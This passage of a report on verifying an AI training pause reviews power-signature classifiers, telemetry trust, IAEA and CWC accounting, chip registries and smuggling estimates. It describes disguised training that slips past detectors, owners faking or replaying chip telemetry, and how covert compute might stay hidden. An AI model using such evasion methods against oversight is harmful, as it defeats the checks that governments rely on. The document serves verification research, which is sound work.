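Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor that the chip's owner does not control. They clamped a current probe, a coil that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, to the power cables of a single H200, another Nvidia data-centre chip. The probe took only one kind of measurement, but it did so 10 million times a second, in recordings that each lasted five seconds.

The researchers made 930 ordinary recordings. Most were of 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, running inference or one of three types of training. The rest covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. The classifier used 30 features, mostly the share of the signal at different frequencies, and none that depended on the overall power level. It sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models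 that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

Another 680 recordings contained four kinds of disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp again tested the classifier on each kind without first giving it examples of that kind. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three kinds of disguise, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest. They then added a rule that detects the dip in power during the optimizer update, which raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. They wrote this rule after seeing where the classifier failed, so it might do less well against a new disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would be a serious drawback for a developer in a hurry.

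Gargiulo and Kulp still got almost 95 per cent accuracy after reducing their extremely fast sampling to about 38,000 readings a second, so a simpler probe might do. A bigger weakness is that their inference recordings only cover the model processing a prompt, not writing an answer word by word. Like Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, theirs leaves out much of what a working chatbot service does.

### The rhythm of a whole data centre

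A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on each of 100,000 chips, but it measures only their combined power and takes far fewer readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) argues that one sign of training is still detectable in these readings. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate at high power and then exchange their gradients at lower power. They all have to wait for the slowest chip, so the whole group's power drops by about 30 per cent roughly once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because users' requests start and finish at irregular times.

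The training rhythm drifts, for example when chips overheat or the network becomes congested. To track the rhythm, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their software divides a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

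In tests with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. It detected every run even when training made up only a fifth of the load. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise. With the one hardest to detect, the software missed up to 73 per cent of the five-minute records, but over a full day it detected 87 per cent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. In a small trial, training with this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

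All these detection rates come from simulated power records. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real service. On a single A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent. The large swings should appear when many chips work in step, and a measurement at a real data centre would test that.

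The software detects a regular schedule, whatever the cause. Evaluating a model on a large batch of questions can produce a similar rhythm, and so can servers that only read prompts. A data centre may also have equipment that smooths power swings to protect the electricity grid, which could hide the rhythm from the meter. The verifier would then have to put a meter between that equipment and the chips.

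A power meter is even worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated on A100s that a power record could leave room for undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Their upper limit was 1.16, which is more than the machine's full capacity, so at that limit the record rules out nothing. The limit falls to 0.059 only if the verifier can rely on several extra conditions, some of which no verifier can ensure today.

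This is a serious problem for a pause that bans only training above a stated size. A small permitted run also has a rhythm, and total energy use is too imprecise to show whether a run is above the limit. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even accurately separating training from inference would not be enough to expose covert AI development.

### When most flags are false

Suppose a verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on a data centre with 10,000 chips, 100 of which are secretly training AI. At 98.9 per cent recall, it flags about 99 of those 100. It also flags 3.06 per cent of the 9,900 chips that are not training, or about 303. Only 99 of the 402 flags, or about 25 per cent, are correct.

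In general, if a fraction f of the chips is training, r is the recall and a is the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

r × f / [r × f + a × (1 − f)].

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.39 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct, because 62 per cent of the runs were training. During a pause, that share should be close to zero. In a fully compliant data centre with 10,000 chips, the classifier would still wrongly flag about 306 chips.

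Repeated readings help if the errors are independent, as when they come from random fluctuations. If the verifier acts only on chips that test positive twice, the false-positive rate falls to 0.0306^2, or about 0.09 per cent. This would produce about 98 true flags and 9 false ones. Requiring a third positive reading would leave 97 true flags and, on average, less than one false one.

Many errors have a lasting cause. A chip that spends all day on bulk evaluation may look like it is training at every reading, so a second reading only repeats the mistake. If a third of the 303 false flags came from chips like this, about 100 would remain after any number of repeats, and barely half of all flags would be correct. Missed training can persist in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a day of the hardest disguise, and 13 per cent of the 200 runs went undetected. They found that for 25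 runs, the same test would not have raised an alarm however long it continued.

In such cases the verifier needs other evidence, such as the owner's record of what the flagged chips were doing. The location of the flags can also help, because a large training run uses many chips in step. 99 flags in neighbouring racks at the same moment are therefore more worrying than 303 scattered ones, although a big evaluation job could also produce a cluster.

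### Who controls the sensor

An accurate classifier does not help if the readings it uses are false. The chip's own readings reach the verifier through software controlled by whoever runs the computer, so an owner could report invented values or replay a recording of innocent work. A cloud company can reasonably rely on these readings to check its customers because it runs the machines itself, but a government cannot rely on them to check a rival's data centre, where the rival controls the software.

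Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on three protections. The owner must not be able to alter the readings the chip reports, the chip must sign them so that nobody can swap them on the way to the verifier, and the verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is genuine. In their study of hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant readings and monitoring software of this kind do not exist yet. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* compares the problem with Galmon, a project in which volunteers monitor Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Galmon's task was easier because nobody was trying to fool the volunteers with false signals.

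A sensor that the verifier owns does not rely on the chip's software, and it can detect things the chip does not report. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with the reading from a meter at the wall socket. The meter read 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported during ordinary work, and 180 to 230 watts more during some disguised training.

But the verifier has to get the sensor into the building and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp write that a probe on the chip would probably require a continuous presence on site. They also note that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of AI models, so a host has good reason to refuse a fast probe. A meter that takes a few readings a second at the building's power supply should reveal much less.

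### Comparison with test-ban monitoring

| Method | Range | What else can produce the signal | Access needed | Who controls the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Hundreds or thousands of kilometres | Earthquakes and, at small yields, quarry blasts | None at the test site | The treaty organization and other countries |
| Thermal images of a switched-off site | A drone's flight or a satellite's orbit | Any other use of the chips | None on the ground | The verifier or a commercial company |
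| The chip's own readings | Inside the chip | Some inference and other heavy computing | A trusted link to every chip | The owner, unless the hardware prevents tampering |
| Current probe | The chip's power cable | Some inference and other heavy computing | Every server under test | The verifier |
| Building power meter | The site's power supply | Any work with a regular rhythm | One or more points on the site | The verifier |

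A data centre that is supposed to be switched off is the only target nearly as easy to monitor as a nuclear explosion. Outsiders can check it for heat without the owner's permission, and a large amount of heat would have almost no innocent explanation. Unlike seismologists, though, they have to know where to look, and finding an unlisted data centre is a separate problem.

The three methods that might distinguish training from inference in an operating data centre all need equipment at the site or inside the chips, so they depend on the suspected party's consent. If two governments disagreed about a power record from inside a data centre, a third country would usually have no independent data collected from a distance, like NORSAR's on Lop Nor.

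The signal is also less dependable than an explosion's. Training always needs a backward pass and a weight update, but the pattern a meter records depends on how engineers schedule them. New chips or software could change that pattern even if no one intended to deceive the verifier, so the verifier would have to keep updating its tests.

Seismologists can check their methods against decades of recorded explosions and earthquakes. For AI training, a verifier would need similar records from large data centres, with and without training, where the activity is known for certain. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

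## How declarations and accounting support a claim of absence

A power meter helps only at a data centre the verifier knows about. Arms-control inspectors have the same problem with weapons plants and storage bunkers, and they usually start by asking the inspected state for a declared baseline.

A declaration makes inspection manageable, even when the state is suspected of cheating, because it gives inspectors specific claims to check one at a time. A list of 40 sites, with the quantities at each, contains hundreds of these claims. The figures also have to agree with each other. If a state reports that it bought 50 tonnes of a chemical, used 30 and has 10 left, it must explain the other 10. Its supplier may also have reported selling it 70 tonnes. A cheating state has to keep its false figures consistent for years, both with each other and with records that other countries hold.

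A declaration also lowers inspectors' burden of proof. Without one, inspectors who find an unknown hall of uranium-enrichment centrifuges have to argue about its purpose. If the state has promised to list every such hall, leaving one out is itself a violation.

### Chemical stockpiles and factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it holds, where they are and how much agent each store contains. By the same deadline, it must also declare every plant that has made such weapons since 1946. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of agent between them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the stores against the declarations and monitored the destruction. In July 2023 they confirmed that the last of the declared stockpiles had been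 destroyed.

An ordinary factory can make ingredients for weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes as well as mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) therefore requires states to declare parts of their civilian industry, with stricter limits for more dangerous chemicals.

| Group | Example | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Yearly amount that opens a plant to routine inspection |
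|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin | 100 grams, or any amount for defence research | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: weapon ingredients with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

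Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible plants. An average plant had about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year, though the chance was higher for plants handling more dangerous chemicals. Inspectors give Schedule 2 plants at least 48 hours' notice. They compare production records with the declaration, check that the equipment suits the declared process, and may take samples to confirm that the plant is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. Sampling tests directly for absence, but only at the inspected plant at the time of the visit.

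The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing states report about the same trade. The two figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different customs rules, so a mismatch justifies little more than asking questions. Routine inspections cover only declared plants, so the CWC relies on challenge inspections for undeclared ones.

### The plutonium balance

Nuclear inspectors try to account for the material itself. The IAEA divides nuclear plants into areas and requires a full inventory of each. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes what the plant has to list: the type of material, its quantity, its exact location, its physical form and any changes since the last report. Inspectors then test whether the figures balance over a period, usually about a year:

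material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no theft or loss, the difference between a plant's recorded and measured plutonium would be zero. In practice it almost never is, because plants have to measure plutonium dissolved in acid, stuck in pipes and mixed into waste.

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the measurement error at a plant of that size is 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the balance is 80 kg. That is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg, roughly the amount of plutonium a state would need for one bomb.

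Suppose this year's balance shows 30 kg missing. That is nearly four significant quantities, yet measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large in about one year out of three. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A thief would have to take about twice that amount, 264 kg or 33 significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft. Stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6.

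Closing the books every month makes sudden thefts easier to detect. Each balance then covers 667 kg, so the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the reliably detectable amount to 22 kg. But someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month would still have 8 kg after a year without causing a noticeable shortfall in any month. Adding up the 12 balances does not necessarily reveal the theft either. The standard deviation for the year is 23 kg if the monthly errors are independent, and 80 kg again if they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument.

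Large discrepancies also occur without any sign of theft. In 2003 Japan reported that its much smaller Tokai plant had accumulated a plutonium shortfall of 206 kg since 1977. After reassessing losses to waste and radioactive decay, it reduced the figure to 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities.

### Seals, cameras and the search for undeclared sites

Since the balance cannot rule out the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large plant, the IAEA also watches the places where material could leave. After measuring the contents of a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that should show any tampering. At the next visit, the inspector can check the seal instead of measuring again. Cameras record activity in storage areas, and radiation detectors monitor routes out of the building. These measures, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance, preserve "continuity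 of knowledge", an unbroken record linking today's stock to an earlier measurement.

These measures can detect small thefts because their sensitivity does not depend on how much material the plant handles. A detector at a door has the same chance of detecting 8 kg of plutonium whether the plant processes 80 kg a year or 8,000 kg. However, detectors cover only the doors that inspectors know about, so inspectors check a plant against its drawings during construction, before concrete hides the pipes.

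All of this applies to declared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had been checking declared material for years and finding it in order. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its production of centrifuges and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes with only two hours'. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can find microscopic particles of uranium and measure their enrichment.

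The IAEA compares the results with satellite images, trade data and published information. Krawec describes the agency's software, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to confirm or discard. Information from outside the state makes a false declaration harder to sustain. The IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has an Additional Protocol in force, and often only after years of work. For other states with full safeguards, its conclusion covers only declared material.

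### Four declarations under test

North Korea's first declaration quickly failed verification. In May 1992 it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA tested this claim using plutonium-241, which turns into americium at a known rate, about 5 per cent in the first year. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of separation. The samples indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that supposedly came from the same fuel.

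This proved that the declaration was incomplete, but the IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 it asked to visit two suspected waste sites to find out. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the history of the fuel.

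South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, but did not disclose them until March 1993. Inspectors had to find out whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever produced. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared the natural uranium fed in with the enriched uranium and waste that came out. The first calculations left a discrepancy, but after more work the IAEA judged that the amounts were consistent, given the uncertainties in such old data.

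A reconstruction like this could not rule out a few missing kilograms, but other evidence supported it. South Africa let inspectors visit undeclared sites and talk to people who had worked on the bombs, and inspectors watched as it made its nuclear test shafts unusable. Even so, the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

In 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of them without keeping full records. Accounting still exposed some of its lies. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but inspectors learned that it had imported about 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain where some 17 tonnes had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents.

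The same method later produced a misleading result. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document recording the use of 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix said that inspectors had to treat this amount as unaccounted for. Governments that favoured an invasion treated such gaps as hidden weapons. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles, only munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

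Records would likely have been missing whether Iraq had hidden its weapons or secretly destroyed them, so their absence was weak evidence for either. Iraq's earlier lies were a better reason for suspicion. But those lies also left Iraq with little way to prove the truth, because it had destroyed the weapons that inspectors could have counted.

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams had removed all the declared chemicals by June 2014. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration, as well as traces of nerve agents that Syria could not explain, and Syria amended the declaration many times. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for another sarin attack. By then the declaration was clearly incomplete, but the OPCW still could not find the missing weapons.

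That changed after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September it had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria was also working with inspectors that month to destroy previously undeclared weapons, according to Hammoud (*Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). By October the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to Jeles (*Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). Hammoud and Jeles both write for Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in presenting the new government as cooperative, but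 the OPCW's confirmation that the bombs were destroyed does not depend on their reports.

### Iran's broken baseline

Inspectors can lose track of material they have already counted, as happened in Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran has not let them back into the bombed facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 per cent uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. It contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, which are defined as 25 kg of uranium-235 each.

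The estimate does not show where the uranium is now. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that all of the 60 per cent material could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

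Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. A rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021 would have required it to report the plant as soon as it decided to build it. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" and still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The following week, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told member states that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

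Iran has argued that the attacks and the threat of more have made normal inspections legally and practically impossible. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that there is now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They also cited the IAEA's finding that it cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. After Iraq, that finding is best read narrowly. It means the IAEA lacks the evidence to tell whether the uranium is still in the tunnels or Iran has moved it.

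Rauf thinks inspectors could rebuild the baseline from records made shortly before the attacks, which include a count of tagged uranium cylinders. They would help Iran recover the material, sort it by enrichment and reconstruct the balance for each area. The bombing may have scattered some of the uranium, however, so any that is missing could have been lost or secretly diverted. Inspectors may be able to match tagged cylinders to their records, but they have no records of centrifuges built after Iran removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) has written that it will not be possible to restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran has made.

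### What made a declaration believable

Stocks can be moved before inspectors arrive, so the most useful checks examined past production. In South Africa, inspectors asked how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent would be checking factory and sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global registry of computing hardware as part of a system for pausing large training runs, and cites the nuclear and chemical regimes as models. Chips are separate objects, so a careful count would avoid the 1 per cent measurement error of plutonium accounting, but even a perfect count would not show what the chips had computed.

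Forensic evidence was most valuable when the state was lying. North Korea could falsify its records, but it could not change the americium in its plutonium. A chip keeps no comparable trace of the work it did a year ago, so inspectors would need records made at the time, such as the fingerprints of weights in Shavit's scheme. Someone would have to start collecting those records before any dispute began.

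Cooperation also counted as evidence, though its value depended on the state's history. South Africa's openness was persuasive because a state with a hidden stock would have taken a large risk by being so open. By early 2003 Iraq was giving inspectors prompt access to most sites, but after 12 years of false or incomplete declarations, its cooperation convinced few of the governments that already distrusted it. Syria cooperated fully only under a new government.

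The IAEA needed 19 years to reach its broadest conclusion about South Africa, and inspectors are still working on Syria's declaration after 13 years. A training pause might end before a verifier finishes checking the first declaration, which is a strong reason to begin the inventory before the pause.

No such inventory exists yet. Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and proposed that data-centre operators submit confidential lists of their chips and other hardware. Krawec rates this as hard for now because no international body has the power to require it. A public database of company announcements, research papers and hardware shipments would be much easier to build, since researchers would not need permission from governments or AI companies. It could help expose a false declaration, but it would not oblige anyone to declare their hardware.

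## Counting AI chips and searching for undeclared data centres

An inventory of AI chips would work much like the plutonium balance. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because few plants can make them and training a large model requires a great many. They should also be easier to count than plutonium.

It is harder to decide how many missing chips matter. The IAEA can aim to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, but a chip keeps computing for years, so the answer depends on how long its owner has:

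total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice. At 40 per cent, a reasonable assumption, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3, takes roughly 965 H100s for 30 days, or 79 for a year.

Inspectors could leave phones and laptops out of the count. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so a cheaper device almost certainly doesn't contain one. Combining hundreds of weaker chips is possible but inefficient, because they have too little memory and lose time passing data to each other.

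### Four places to count

A chip passes through four stages before anyone can use it, and each stage leaves records. First, a factory etches the processors onto silicon wafers. Only a few companies can do this for AI chips, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed AI deal between the United States and China, says this stage is easy to control because every important chip designer and factory is in one of those two countries or in a place that depends on them.

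The processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. A company such as Foxconn or Supermicro then builds the units into servers, often eight to a server.

Inspectors can check these records against each other, as they do in the chemical trade. An H100 uses five memory stacks. If a packaging plant reports making one million H100s but its suppliers delivered six million stacks, the plant has to explain the extra million, enough for another 200,000 chips. Some will be spares or will have broken during assembly, so the figures will never match exactly.

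The first stage is the least exact. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors of the H100's size, and some are always defective. A factory that processed 100,000 wafers and falsely reported 5 per cent of the processors as defective could set aside 300,000 good ones. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the rejects and watching the factory destroy them. Whoever hid the processors would also need memory and packaging for them, and would have to falsify those records too.

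After assembly, the trail becomes much harder to follow. Servers go to cloud companies, distributors and second-hand dealers in dozens of countries. A registry would require every owner to report the serial numbers it holds, their location and each sale. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of sites and compare the chips with the list. The result is a balance:

produced = declared + destroyed or failed + unaccounted for.

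Suppose manufacturers have made ten million chips. Owners declare 9.4 million and report that 500,000 have failed, which leaves 100,000, or 1 per cent, unaccounted for. If inspectors can confirm only 350,000 of the failures, the gap could be as large as 250,000, because owners may have reported working chips as failed. A treaty could prevent this by requiring owners to keep failed chips until an inspector has seen them. An owner could also declare chips at a site after moving them elsewhere, which only a physical count would reveal.

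For a single country, the balance also has to include imports and exports, and this is where today's records are weakest.

### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules for years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, which is close to the bottom of the range, so anything above that is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

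Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

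*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's complex ownership may have ties to China. Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that Nvidia was still investigating. A sales record shows who bought a chip, but the chip may have moved since the sale.

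Trade records show only a small part of this traffic. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at $31,000 each, which is less than 0.1% of Epoch's median. Criminal cases can involve far more. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro cofounder over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company, according to Fortune (2026). The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

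Physical checks can also fail. Allen, a policy researcher, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had deceived inspectors who came to look at servers. Inspectors therefore need a way to confirm the identity of the chips themselves.

A finished model may also show which chips were used to make it. In November 2026 researchers reported finding traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). If the method holds up, such traces could serve as an unintended record of production, a little like the americium in North Korea's plutonium. But inspectors would need access to the model, which a secret project would not release. The traces also can't show where the chips are, and Chinese companies can use chips in other countries remotely.

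China could declare smuggled chips during a pause, since many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. But American inspectors would not know how many to expect. If China declared 400,000, that would fit Epoch's range, but so would a true total of 1.6 million, which would leave 1.2 million undeclared.

### The MIRI draft: put the chips where inspectors can see them

Two groups have proposed how governments might close this gap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the stricter design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, possibly for decades.

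The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in other countries. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move them all into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

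The chip limit fits the upper threshold well. At 40 per cent utilization, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the chip limit does little to enforce the lower threshold. An evader could also try to link 60 such groups over the internet and reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, though slow connections would make this difficult.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even if new production soon dwarfs them, because there would still be enough of today's chips to train a dangerous model. They also reject a voluntary register, because some owners would refuse to take part and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

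Another objection is that the draft is too lenient. As long as the chips exist, a country can leave the agreement and start training at once, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so people can keep using existing AI models, and Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They admit that the political will is missing and that the plan would be less effective the longer governments waited.

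### Plan A: keep the missing share small

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different kind of deal, which the group calls Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies keep training models under a shared ceiling that rises over time, then pause for some years when AI roughly matches the most brilliant humans.

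The two governments would first take joint control of new chips and then find the existing ones. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to many of the rest. The chips would then move to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote a small part of the scenario but does not speak for the group, puts the share of existing chips that governments could trace at 98.5 per cent.

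The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that when the deal starts China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that the United States carries out the policies competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. One branch of the scenario uses about 500,000. These are projections for 2029, and 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be a far larger share of the world's chips today.

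The hidden percentage also depends on whether it is a share of China's chips or of the world's. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at inspected sites. But the supplement's percentages refer to the world's capacity. If China had a fifth of that capacity, or 40 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be nearly 4 per cent of China's chips.

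The estimate rests largely on judgement. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and they remain uncertain.

### What 1.5 million hidden chips could do

At 40 per cent utilization, 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform

1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP a second.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the daily total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times the size of GPT-3's, would take about two days. The covert project would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes. These times assume that the chips can work together efficiently, which would be hard if they were scattered across a country.

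*Introducing Plan A* treats such a project as tolerable because it would be competing with 200 million chips, about half of them doing AI research and development. It estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach explosive growth in capabilities. The plan tries to keep it that slow by restricting new algorithms and letting progress come mostly from more chips, because a stolen algorithm is as useful to a hidden project as to an open one, while new chips at an inspected site don't help a hidden project.

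Some critics object that, by one common estimate, a human brain does about as much computing as a single H100, so a hidden stock of this size might need only a much better algorithm to become dangerous. The project's researchers could also rediscover the methods that the deal restricts. The paper's figure of a decade depends on that not happening, and counting chips cannot rule it out.

Others worry more about the declared chips. Plan A would add a vast number of them, and a government that abandoned the deal could use them all to race ahead in AI. Plan A accepts that a collapse of the deal is probably a bigger danger than a covert project. It proposes arranging for each side to be able to destroy the other's computing capacity if the deal broke down. It also suggests that a version that limits the supply of chips could work about as well.

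### Searching for sites that nobody declared

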